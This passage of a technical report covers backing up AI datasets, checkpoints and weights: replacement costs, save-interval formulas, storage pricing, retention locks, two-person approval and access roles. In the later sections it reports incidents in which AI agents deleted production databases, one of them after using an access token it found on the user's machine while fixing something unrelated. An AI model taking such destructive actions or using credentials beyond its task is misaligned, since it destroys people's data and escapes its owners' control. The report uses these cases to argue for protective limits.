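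Retraining on the first few replacement ratings can also make a model worse. One model in these experiments already summarized fairly well, beating the reference summary 41% of the time. After training on 230 human-rated examples, it won only 20% of the time, and it needed about 6,000 examples to return to its original win rate.

### Answers that another model wrote

Answers from a teacher model are usually the cheapest training data to make. Regenerating the 105,005 helpfulness conversations that Banerjee and colleagues made would cost roughly $1,070, or about one cent each.

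Training data generated by other models can be hard to replace because those models may no longer be available. *Writing-RL* (2025) used $608.71 worth of reference answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone who kept a copy can still run it. The other three were commercial services that their providers can withdraw, and OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o.

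A provider can also change a model without retiring it. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with public weights, partly because a commercial one might have been updated during their study. A provider may also change its terms of service to forbid customers to train models on its answers, and the team then can't use the teacher for this purpose even though it still works.

Even the same teacher model writes different answers each time unless the team has saved the prompts and random seeds. Banerjee and colleagues gave their teacher a randomly chosen character for each conversation and generated two possible final replies. A second model then compared the replies 32 times, and the majority result decided between them. Repeating this process would give a similar dataset with different conversations. The saved answers are therefore worth backing up even though they were cheap to generate.

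### Filtering and labelling decisions

Turning raw data into training data usually involves a long series of choices, and a team that saved neither the code nor the results has to make them again. For example, Oh et al. rejected any image whose shorter side was under 256 pixels, which removed 46% of the images they had downloaded. An engineer who remembered the limit as 224 or 512 would end up with a different dataset from the same files.

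Removing duplicates requires similar choices. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), 54% of the entries in LAION's English-language dataset of about 2 billion images share their caption with another entry. Deleting all of them would remove 54% of the dataset, while keeping one entry per caption would remove 39%. Searching for repeated links instead of captions finds about a tenth as many duplicates.

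Some filters are trained models. To make FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a language model score half a million pieces of text for educational quality, trained a smaller model to imitate the scores, and kept text that the smaller model scored at least 3 out of 5. A team that loses a private filter like this has to build a new one, which will keep different text near the cut-off.

Following a written description of how a dataset was made may not produce the same data. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023), researchers tried to recreate ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images, by searching LAION's captions for ImageNet's categories. The result looked very unlike the original. ImageNet's creators had paid people to look at the images and choose which to keep, and searching captions doesn't reproduce those choices.

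Labelling decisions take little space to save. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) has a dataset that records three reviewers' choices and the rule applied for every changed label. The reviewers corrected 211 of 363 flagged items, so anyone starting again from the raw labels would have to find and correct those errors again. A list of the 325.5 million images that Oh and colleagues kept from this source would also be small, about 10 GB at 32 bytes per entry. The list can't restore a missing image, but it saves the team from repeating the selection.

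### Getting the data back out of a model

If the dataset is lost but the model survives, the owner can recover something from the model, but rarely the original examples, because large base models don't have room to store them. The first stage of training the 32-billion-weight Olmo model used 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 22 TB of text at four bytes per token. The weights take up 64 GB, about 340 times less.

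That argument doesn't apply to small fine-tunes. The hospital's 5,000 letters and notes are about 40 MB of text, far smaller than the 16 GB an 8-billion-weight model takes up. But training adjusts the weights to predict text and doesn't store the letters in a form the owner could look up. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that appeared many times in training. Without the original, though, the owner can't tell an accurately reproduced letter from a plausible fabrication, which is dangerous in a medical record.

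Researchers have had some success recovering partial information about training data from a model's weights. *WARP* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much of each type of text went into training. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the estimates were off by about 10 percentage points on average. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for reconstructing the training examples themselves, but only under strict assumptions about the data and the training. The method also uses the distance between the starting and final weights, so the owner must have both.

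*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) probably has the most useful result for recovery. Its method searches a large public collection for texts that would train a model towards the surviving weights. Models trained on these substitutes sometimes performed almost as well as the original. The method doesn't recover the lost data itself, and it needs a public collection that contains suitable text, which is unlikely to exist for something like one hospital's discharge letters.

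The owner can also train a successor on the surviving model's answers. Training a successor this way preserves much of the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. It can't restore the doctors' corrections, which the hospital would need to check those mistakes or to train a better model later. An attacker who reaches the dataset may well reach the model too.

### When data is easy to replace

A widely copied public dataset is easy to replace. Longpre and colleagues report at least 100,000 downloads each for C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, so many people presumably still have copies. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image dataset whose publisher stores the images itself instead of relying on links. The images are in the public domain, so anyone may keep and share a copy. The publisher replaces images that must be removed, so a later download may differ slightly.

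A dataset's download count can overstate how many copies of the data exist. CommonPool had over 2 million downloads by July 2025, but people were downloading links to the images rather than the images themselves. A team that loses its CommonPool images has to collect them again from the original websites, unless another team will share its copy.

A second host doesn't protect access to a dataset if the same organization controls both. 404 Media's *Massive AI dataset back online after being cleaned of child sexual abuse material* reports that LAION took LAION-5B down from its own site and from Hugging Face after researchers found links to suspected child abuse images in it. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024, about eight months after the researchers' report (LAION, 2024). In the meantime, a team that had lost its copy couldn't get the dataset from either place. Nobody should restore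 the original from an old backup, because of the illegal material. Before leaving a public dataset out of its backups, a team should check that independent organizations host the files themselves, not just links.

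## What should be copied, how often, and how fast can it be restored?

Most teams that train models already save checkpoints regularly, but they do it to recover from crashes. A training job saves its checkpoints to fast storage that the whole cluster can reach, and it often deletes old ones to free space. Anyone who takes over the job's account can therefore delete them all. A backup against attackers has to be stored where the training job can't delete it. It also needs its own schedule, because the usual rule for timing checkpoints assumes that saved checkpoints survive.

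### How often to save against crashes

Saving more often takes up more training time but reduces the work lost when something breaks. Young published the standard formula for the best interval between saves in 1974, and Daly refined it in 2006, according to *SPARe* (2026).

Suppose each save pauses training for a time $\delta$, failures come every $M$ on average, and the team saves at intervals of $T$. Saving takes up a fraction $\delta/T$ of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, which costs a fraction $T/2M$. The total loss, and the interval that makes it smallest, are

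$$\frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}, \qquad T_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{2\delta M}.$$

If a save takes 1 minute and failures come every 180 minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. The run then loses 5.3% of its time to saving and another 5.3% to redoing work lost in failures. Saving once an hour would raise the total loss from 10.5% to 18%, and saving every five minutes would raise it to 21%.

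A failure every three hours is realistic for a very large run. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts that Meta's Llama 3 training in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, but still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

Smaller clusters fail less often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of a model with 102 billion weights on 480 chips in late 2025. Each save took about 18 seconds and a run failed every 56 hours on average, so the formula gives a best interval of 45 minutes. The team saved every 133.5 minutes and lost 2.2% of its time instead of 1.3%. In a later phase it saved every 81.5 minutes when the best interval was 58 minutes, and lost only 0.1 percentage points more than the minimum. A rough estimate of the best interval is therefore good enough.

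*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on a trillion-weight model, independently derives the same square-root rule and reports using a 48-minute interval. *GoCkpt* (2025) argues that teams gain more from faster saving and loading than from tuning the interval. By the formula, cutting the save time to a quarter halves the smallest possible loss.

On the largest clusters, restarting takes so long that the interval between saves matters much less. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's training on about 100,000 chips fails every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart. This leaves only 44% of the time for training, however often the job saves. Restarting only the group of machines that contained the fault, while the others carried on, raised this to 80%.

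A team should also keep some older checkpoints, because the newest may contain errors. Faulty chips sometimes produce wrong numbers without crashing. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. On a run with about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical faults to seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

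### How often to copy off-site

Young's formula doesn't help if an attacker deletes every checkpoint on the shared storage. The team then loses the whole run, whether it saved every 19 minutes or every two hours.

The formula's inputs don't fit an off-site copy either. Software can send the copy in the background while training continues, so the cost is mostly storage rather than paused chips. The average time between attacks is also unknown. If each copy costs $1 and an hour of training is worth $160, the same formula in dollars gives an interval of 33 hours for one attack every ten years and 105 hours for one every hundred years. It is more practical to set the interval by deciding how much work the company is willing to lose.

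The $160 is the hourly cost of 64 chips at $2.50 each, slightly below October's price. The table shows what an attack would cost in chip time if it destroyed everything on the cluster.

| Off-site copy | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every 6 hours | $480 | $960 |
| Daily | $1,920 | $3,840 |
| Weekly | $13,440 | $26,880 |
| None, during a 30-day run | $57,600 | $115,200 |

Storing a copy costs far less than this. Amazon has listed its ordinary cloud storage at about $0.023 per gigabyte per month for years. At that price, the 980 GB checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights costs about $23 a month, or $270 a year. A company that trains all year would save money with one daily copy if the chance of losing its cluster to an attack were above about 0.5% a year. Prices vary, so the company should get a current quote. Even at five times the price, the threshold would be 2.4%.

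Copying every six hours instead of daily saves another $1,440 per attack. With one attack every ten years, that is $144 a year, so it is worth doing only if the extra copies need no staff attention. Daily copies are a sensible default for a run of this size. A run on 6,400 chips would lose $192,000 in an average attack with daily copies, so it should be copied more often.

One copy that the software overwrites every night isn't enough, because the next backup may replace it with a damaged version. Keeping checkpoints from yesterday, last week and last month costs about $68 a month.

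Copying every checkpoint off-site gets expensive. Lablup reports that each save on its cluster was about 1,295 GB and that the shared storage grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, mostly from checkpoints. Storing 510 TB at Amazon's price would cost $11,700 a month. Keeping only seven daily checkpoints would take up 9 TB and cost about $210 a month.

### What to copy first

A company that can't copy everything should first copy the files it could not replace at any price. The schedule below is a starting point for an organization like the hospital.

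| Priority | Artifacts | When to copy | How long to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private data, human labels and corrections | Hourly while people are adding to them | As long as they are useful and the law allows |
| 2 | Final weights and adapters, with their exact base model | When the model goes into use | While it is in use, and while anyone may question its past decisions |
| 3 | Code, settings, seeds, provenance records and evaluation sets | At every change | As long as the model they belong to |
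| 4 | Selected checkpoints | Daily during a run | Until the final model passes its tests |
| 5 | Vector indexes and other files that software can rebuild | Weekly, or never | Latest version only |

Human labels come first because they are expensive to replace and take up almost no space. If twenty of the hospital's doctors each rate answers for three hours a week at $150 an hour, they produce $9,000 worth of labels a week. An attack could destroy a full week of that work if the labels are copied weekly, but only about $225 worth if they are copied hourly during a 40-hour working week. Each copy would be a few megabytes at most.

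Final weights come next because a second training run would not reproduce them exactly. The recipe is third, although losing it could cost more than losing the weights. Their order rarely matters because the recipe is so small that the team can copy both. The hospital's letters, recipe, final weights and base model together take up less than 300 GB, which costs about $7 a month to store.

Checkpoints lose most of their value when the training run ends, so the team can delete most of them. If the team plans to continue training the model later, it should keep the last checkpoint with its optimizer state.

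Indexes are last, but a company with hundreds of millions of documents might need days to rebuild one. If it can't do without search for that long, the index should move up the list. The public base model is in the second row because its publisher may withdraw or change it.

The best order for restoring files is different. After an attack, the hospital would restore the final weights first so that doctors could use the system again, and it could leave the old ratings until the next day.

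What to back up also depends on how a company uses AI. For example, the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* recommends that a company whose chatbot runs on another company's model back up the chatbot's standing instructions, the documents it searches, their embeddings (the numbers in the vector index) and its settings. For a fraud detector, the guide recommends backing up the latest clean dataset and model versions.

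A recovery plan should name a substitute for any part of the system that another company runs, because the customer can't restore that company's service from backup. Slater-Robins (2026), in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, recalls that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of two to three hours in early September.

### The 3-2-1 rule

The best-known rule for backups is to keep three copies of the data, on two different kinds of storage, with one copy off-site. People usually credit it to the photographer Peter Krogh. The original counts as one of the three, so the hospital could follow the rule by keeping the files on its training server, a second copy on a separate storage system in the same building, and a third with a cloud company.

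Each part of the rule deals with a different accident. A third copy helps if one backup is unreadable, a second kind of storage helps if a whole product line has a defect, and the off-site copy survives a fire. But the rule dates from a time when people worried mostly about broken disks, and an intruder with the right password can delete every copy, including the off-site one.

Later versions of the rule try to deal with this. Veeam's *US Federal Government Best Practices for AI Protection* recommends 3-2-1-1-0 for AI systems. The extra 1 is a copy that is either offline or immutable (nobody can change or delete it before a set date). This copy is probably the most important part of the rule for recovering from attacks. The 0 means no errors when the owner checks the backups, including by test-restoring some of them. Veeam sells backup software, but the advice is sound.

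Several common arrangements don't count as extra copies:

- Ten checkpoints in the same folder count as one copy, because one command can delete them all.
- Mirrored disks, which hold the same data at all times, protect against a broken disk but repeat every deletion.
- A folder that synchronizes with the cloud has the same problem, unless the cloud service keeps old versions and the attacker can't delete those.

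### Full and incremental copies

A full backup copies every file, while an incremental backup copies only what has changed since the previous backup. Suppose a company has a 20 TB dataset that grows by 100 GB a day. Seven daily full backups would take up about 140 TB, but one full backup and six incremental ones would take up less than 21 TB.

Incremental backups make restoring harder. To get back to Saturday's state, the company has to restore Sunday's full backup and then six incremental ones in order. If Wednesday's is damaged, the company can restore everything up to Tuesday but may lose some later changes. Regular full backups limit how many incremental ones the company has to restore.

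Incremental backups work well for datasets because people mostly add new records and leave old ones unchanged. They save little space for the weights of a model in training, since an hour of training changes almost every table of weights and makes an incremental backup about as large as a full one.

Deduplication fails for the same reason. It splits files into small blocks and stores each identical block once. Two checkpoints taken an hour apart may describe nearly the same model, but each block holds thousands of weights, and changing one digit in any of them makes it a different block.

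Specialized compression software can usually shrink a model's weights by roughly 30%, which would reduce a 140 GB file to about 100 GB. Ordinary compression software usually saves less. In the usual 2-byte format, a weight has 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its rough size and 7 for its exact digits. Most weights in a model are of similar size, so specialized software can usually store the 8 size bits in about 3, which reduces the total from 16 bits to 11. The digits look almost random, so software can't shrink them. English text compresses better, often to about a third of its size, because it has so many patterns.

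Deduplication does work for fine-tunes that leave part of the base model unchanged, because those blocks stay identical.

### How long a restore takes

The shortest possible restore time is the total file size divided by the connection speed. Network speeds are measured in bits per second, and a byte has 8 bits, so a 10-gigabit-per-second connection carries at most 1.25 GB per second.

| Files | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
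|---|---|---|
| Final weights, 140 GB | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Resumable checkpoint, 980 GB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| The affected folder in the Beijing case, 89 TB | 8.2 days | 20 hours |

Storing all 89 TB at Amazon's price would have cost the Beijing company about $2,050 a month. The audited recovery cost was $29,000, equal to about 14 months of storage, so on those figures alone a full copy isn't obviously worth the money. Copying only the finished models and the data that staff couldn't download or recompute would have been much cheaper.

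Real restores take longer than the times in the table. On Lablup's cluster, loading a checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average, and the storage system ran at only 21.5% of its maximum read speed. A faster network probably wouldn't have helped much, because requests were queueing elsewhere. If the 89 TB restore ran at the same fraction of its connection's speed, it would take almost four days. At one point in Lablup's project, training took over eight hours to start because programs were competing for the same files.

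Loading the files is only part of a restart. The median downtime after a failure on that cluster was 1.9 hours when software restarted the run automatically and 3.3 hours when staff restarted it by hand. None of those failures involved an attack on the checkpoints. The only reliable way to learn how long a restore takes is to time a large one.

The cheapest cloud archives cost a small fraction of what ordinary cloud storage does, but may take 12 hours or more to make files available for download. They suit old datasets better than a model that customers are waiting for. Cloud companies often also charge for downloads. At $0.09 per gigabyte, restoring 980 GB would cost $88, and restoring 89 TB about $8,000.

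A company that has already set a recovery time can calculate the connection speed it needs. To restore 89 TB in four hours, it would need a connection of about 50 gigabits per second running at full speed. If it can't afford that, it has to restore the essential files first or keep a copy nearby.

### What official texts ask for

European, British and American authorities all mention backups for AI systems, but none of the texts below sets a number of copies or a backup interval. The strictest requirements in these texts apply to only some organizations.

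The EU's AI Act requires the least. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and this robustness can come from redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers can therefore choose whether to keep backups. The explanatory *Recital 75* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act) describes a fail-safe plan as a way for a system to stop safely when something goes wrong, which doesn't involve copying weights. Article 15's rules on cyberattacks cover data poisoning and other manipulation but don't mention deletion.

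Only high-risk systems have to meet Article 15, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). These include credit assessment systems, so a lender's model could be covered, while the hospital's letter-writing model might not be. The requirements don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

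British guidance is more specific but voluntary. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) became the basis for the ETSI standard. Its implementation guide tells organizations to back up models, data and system configurations regularly so that they can restore a known good state. The guide says restoration may not always be possible, and the owner may have to train a new model.

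The ETSI standard requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan for their AI systems. It only recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, so an operator could arguably comply by having a tested plan to retrain the model. As the earlier figures show, such a plan could be reasonable for a cheap fine-tune but not for one that depends on doctors' corrections.

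NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, gives the clearest advice on AI backups. It recommends protected and regularly tested backups of validated model versions, clean training datasets and configuration files. For details, it refers to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies must use.

The catalogue's backup control, CP-9, has optional additions that become mandatory for more critical systems. One of them, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, covers sending backups to another site at a rate that fits the organization's recovery time and recovery point objectives, so an agency would have to do the arithmetic above before choosing its connection. Another requires separate storage for critical information. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CP-9(3) Separate Storage for Critical Information* explains that automated backups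 at another data centre can satisfy it. Such a copy would survive a fire, but an intruder with the password to both sites might still destroy it.

A further addition, described in the Aerospace Corporation's *CP-9(7)*, addresses that weakness by requiring two people to approve deleting a backup. NIST Mapper's *CP 9*, an unofficial index, lists backup testing as standard for systems of moderate and high importance, and separate storage only for those of high importance. It doesn't list two-person approval as standard at any level, so an agency could follow NIST's standard controls and still let one administrator delete every copy.

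## How can copies be kept out of reach of intruders and insiders?

A backup survives an attack only if the account that destroys the originals can't alter or delete the backup. In many organizations, a single login, administrator or automatic process controls both, so an attack or an ordinary mistake can permanently destroy both.

### How copies disappear with the originals

The simplest way for attackers to reach backups is through a shared password. Backups are also exposed when they stay connected to the system they protect. *Offline backups in an online world*, a 2019 post by James L for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes numerous incidents in which ransomware encrypted both the original files and the connected drives that held the backups. In other incidents, it reached backups in the cloud. Backups on a training cluster's shared storage are exposed in the same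 way.

Copies can also disappear without a stolen password:

- A synchronized mirror repeats every deletion.
- A snapshot records what a folder contained at a given moment. The storage system usually keeps it alongside the folder, so an administrator who can delete one can delete the other.
- Old versions of a file expire. If the system keeps them for 30 days and nobody notices the damage for 45, every good version has gone.
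- A system that keeps the last ten copies, however old, is easy to flush out. A broken script that saves ten bad copies in an hour removes all the good ones. NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* therefore recommends keeping copies for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number.

An encrypted backup is also lost if an attacker deletes its key, or if the owner kept the only key on the destroyed server. NCSC suggests printing the master key and putting it in a safe. A typical key is 256 bits, or 64 characters, so it fits on one printed line.

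### The Codefinger attacks

In January 2025 the security company Halcyon reported attacks that used one of Amazon's own encryption features against its customers. *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) describes two victims that kept files on S3, the storage service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The attacker, whom Halcyon named Codefinger, got in with stolen or accidentally published credentials. Codefinger then had S3 encrypt the files with a key that Amazon doesn't store, set the files to be deleted within seven days, and left a ransom note.

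According to AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects*, the attackers used valid credentials rather than a flaw in S3, so it is hard for AWS to tell them from customers using the feature normally. AWS added automatic defences and reports that these stopped a high percentage of attempts.

Victims who had kept another copy could recover their data without the attacker's key, although Halcyon called this impossible. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), a government alert, notes that victims could restore their data if they had turned on versioning, which keeps the earlier version when somebody overwrites a file. Versioning alone is a weak defence, though, because an intruder with wider permissions could delete the earlier versions as well.

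Codefinger's credentials needed permission to read and write files, but not to delete them directly. Removing an account's permission to delete therefore doesn't protect files the account can still overwrite.

AWS has since made this attack harder. In April 2026, it announced in *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* that it was turning off the encryption feature it relies on by default for new storage areas, and for existing ones in accounts that held no files encrypted with it. Existing storage areas in other accounts kept their old settings. According to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, the change is complete, except for new storage areas in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. An intruder who can overwrite files can still ruin them in other ways.

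### Accidents by people and AI agents

Limits on deletion also help when nobody intends harm. Sources told the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an AI agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, according to Tom's Hardware's October 2026 article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

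The broadcaster, TV4, denies that AI was involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and blamed human error. The cause remains in dispute because the newspaper didn't name its sources and TV4 was investigating its own programme. But TV4 confirms that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, but the season has to be recut, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027. A working copy that the server's users couldn't delete would have saved the edit, whether a person or an AI deleted the original.

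The evidence is much better for a case from February 2026, because the person responsible described it himself. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) explains how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wiped the servers and database of his course website. The database held two and a half years of students' work, and all its automatic snapshots were deleted too.

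The agent was using Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy a whole set of servers, networks and databases. According to Fortune (2026), a small set-up mistake on a new laptop caused the software to mix up real systems with duplicates that it could safely remove. Tom's Hardware adds that Claude had advised Grigorev against putting two websites on the same infrastructure, but he didn't think keeping them apart was worth the trouble or cost.

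AWS helped Grigorev restore the database in about 24 hours, after he bought a support plan that added 10% to his bill. AWS evidently still had a copy that his login couldn't delete. He hadn't planned for that, and a company shouldn't count on its provider having such a copy.

### Retention locks

A retention lock makes a copy immutable. How well it works depends on whether an administrator can override it. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes.

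In governance mode, only users with a special permission can delete a locked file or shorten its lock. This protects the file from a faulty training script or an intruder with an ordinary login, but not from an intruder who has stolen the login of an administrator with that permission. The administrator could also delete a locked file by mistake, because Amazon's web page for managing files automatically includes the lock override in every delete request.

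In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten the lock, including the root user, who owns the account. The only way to delete the file before the lock expires is to close the AWS account. Locked backups therefore belong in an account used for nothing else, with the root password kept where an intruder on the network can't find it.

Even a compliance lock doesn't help if the data was already poisoned when it was copied, and it covers only copies made while locking was turned on. Suppose each backup is locked for 30 days, and an intruder turns off locking for new backups on 1 March. By 1 April every old lock has expired, the newer copies never had one, and the intruder can delete everything. A change to the retention settings should therefore trigger an alert of the same severity as a mass deletion.

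The lock needs to last longer than the owner is likely to need to notice damage. For a model in use, the right length is hard to know in advance. AWS offers a variable lock that lasts while a hold is on and for a chosen period after somebody releases it. The hospital could keep its weights locked while doctors use the model and for a year afterwards. An intruder who released the hold would still have to wait a year to delete the weights. A "legal hold" offers less protection because any user with the right permission can remove it at once.

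Locked files on S3 can also appear to have been deleted. An ordinary delete request seems to succeed, but S3 only adds a marker that hides the file, and the locked version remains. An owner who doesn't know this might pay a ransom for files that are still there.

### Separate accounts and pulled copies

AWS recommends copying critical data to a different storage area, and perhaps to a different account. If the backups are in a separate account, a password stolen from the training cluster doesn't open them. The separation gives little protection if the same administrator logs in to both accounts from the same laptop, or if a central company login can reset the passwords of both. Using a second provider removes more of these shared routes of access, and also helps if the first provider closes the account by mistake.

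A training machine that sends, or pushes, its own backups must hold credentials for the backup store, and an intruder on that machine could steal them. It is usually safer for the backup system to pull the files by logging in to the training storage with read-only access and copying whatever is new, because the training machine then needs no backup credentials.

A system that pulls copies still needs to keep old versions, in case the newest files are damaged. Because it can read everything, it is also a tempting target for a thief.

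If the training machine has to push its own backups, it should be able to add new copies but not replace existing ones. James L compares this to storage that can be written only once, and notes that ransomware limited to creating new files can't overwrite existing backups. He also recommends giving as few machines as possible access to the backups, and cancelling their credentials whenever no backup is running.

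### Offline copies

An intruder can't remotely delete files from a disconnected drive. James L's rule is to keep at least one backup offline at all times, which in practice means having two backup drives and never connecting both at once.

This is easy for the hospital, because somebody could copy its 300 GB of files to a fast portable drive in about ten minutes every Friday. It is much harder for the 89 TB folder in the Beijing case, which would need five 20 TB disks. Writing them one after another at 250 MB per second would take about four days.

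Offline copies depend on people remembering to make them, so they tend to be old. An insider with the key to the drawer where a drive is kept can also destroy it without leaving a trace in a server's logs. A drive updated weekly works best as a last resort, in case a locked daily copy fails.

### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion, often called soft delete, hides a deleted file but keeps it for a set time. It is the cheapest protection against accidents. Microsoft lets customers of Azure, its cloud service, choose how long to keep deleted backups, from 14 to 180 days, and offers a setting that prevents anyone from turning the protection off.

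A deletion delay works only if it applies to every way of deleting a file. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports the founder's account that three months of customer data vanished in nine seconds. Railway, which hosted the database, already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but only those made through its website. The agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate.

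This gap had already affected another customer, who lost a database through the same interface on 13 April. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side of the PocketOS case. The agent hadn't been told to delete a database. It was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file on the user's computer. The token gave it full control of the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens with narrower access. The command that deleted the database also deleted the customer's record of its backups, so the backups appeared to be gone.

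Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to the backups.

If somebody deletes a dataset at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour deletion delay runs out at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most staff are back at work. NCSC warns that an attacker can defeat delayed deletion by deleting everything and hoping that nobody looks until the delay is over.

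The delay also covers only the kind of deletion the provider designed it for. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased the contents of a database, but not the storage volume it was on, asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. Railway replied that these were "two very different scenarios", because its safeguards were for deleted volumes. Similarly, delayed deletion of a dataset's folder may not help if a script empties the files inside it.

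### Approval by two people

According to Microsoft, an administrator with high-level access can deliberately delete backups or turn off protections, and so can anyone who steals that administrator's login. Requiring a second person's approval prevents any single account from doing either alone.

Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* explains how this works on Azure. A backup administrator runs the backups, and a security administrator controls who may make dangerous changes to them. To shorten how long backups are kept, for example, the backup administrator asks the security administrator for temporary permission. Azure checks for that permission before making the change, and the security administrator withdraws it afterwards.

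Turning off delayed deletion and removing the approval rule itself always need approval. Other actions, including deleting backups and turning off immutability, need approval by default, but the company can exempt them, so the list of exemptions is worth checking.

The rule stops one dishonest administrator, one stolen login and many careless mistakes. It fails if the two people conspire, if the second approves requests without reading them, or if one person has the passwords for both accounts. It also covers only the backups, so someone with access to the live data can still delete it.

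AWS instead uses approval to regain access to backups. Its *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a separate store with a compliance lock on every copy. According to AWS, an intruder who takes over the account that owns this store can't destroy the copies but can lock the owner out. A group of trusted people can then approve access from a recovery account elsewhere, and the store's administrator can't remove the group without the group's approval.

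Multi-party approval takes some work to set up. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends a second AWS organization with its own user directory, and the approval group has to be shared with each account involved. A bank would probably find this worthwhile, but a five-person start-up would struggle to maintain it.

### Who may do what

Separation of duties means dividing these powers so that no single person or account can destroy both the originals and the copies. The table shows one way to divide them. Working storage is what the training cluster uses every day. The backup store is in a separate account, has compliance locks, and pulls its copies from working storage.

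| Role | Create | Read | Overwrite | Delete | Shorten retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | New checkpoints in working storage | Its own data and checkpoints | No | No | No |
| Researcher | Files in their own project | Their own project | Their own temporary files | Their own temporary files | No |
| Platform administrator | Anything in working storage | Working storage | Working storage | Working storage | No |
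| Backup operator | New backups | Working storage and backups | No | Backups whose lock has expired, with a second person's approval | For future backups only, with a second person's approval |
| AI agent | Files in its own folder | The files its task needs | No | No | No |

The platform administrator can wipe working storage but can't change or delete the backups. The backup operator can't damage working storage, and can delete a backup only after its lock has expired and a second person has agreed. That person should be neither the administrator nor the operator. The same person, or somebody else outside the technical team, can also keep the root password for the backup account.

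Letting a job add checkpoints but not delete old ones takes some care. On an ordinary Linux server, permission to create files in a folder normally includes permission to delete them. One solution is a small separate program that moves each finished checkpoint into a folder the job can only read. On cloud storage, an account that can write new files can usually also replace an old file by reusing its name. With versioning and a lock turned on, the storage system saves the replacement as a new version and keeps the old one.

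The row for the AI agent is realistic only if the agent has its own login and runs on a machine with no other credentials on it. The PocketOS agent used a token it happened to find. Telling an agent not to delete anything is useful, but the agent can still delete files if its permissions allow it, and an agent that misunderstands its task may also misunderstand the instruction. If the agent needs to remove files, it can write a list for a researcher to approve.

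### People who leave or change teams

Access permissions may become outdated within months. In the Beijing case, Wang's old login still worked four weeks after the last notice telling his department to leave the cluster. His command would have failed if the company had removed the department's access on the date of the move, or if it had allowed researchers to delete only their own project's files.

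The person who announces a transfer is usually thinking about moving the data, and nobody is responsible for closing the old access. Attaching permissions to a team instead of to individuals helps because one change then covers everyone. It also helps to give each permission an end date, since people don't ask to lose access they have stopped using but will ask for an extension if they still need it.

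When someone leaves the company, cancelling their main login isn't enough. They may also have created access tokens, scheduled jobs that run under their name, or accounts with outside cloud companies, and they may know shared passwords. If the company is dismissing them, it should cancel their access before or during the meeting. It should also check that they aren't the only person with an encryption key.

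Short-lived credentials make much of the work of removing old access automatic. AWS considers avoiding permanent access keys the most valuable single step against common attacks on its customers. A training job can instead receive credentials that expire after a few hours and renew them while it runs. A copy left on an old laptop stops working by the next day.

### Alerts on mass deletion

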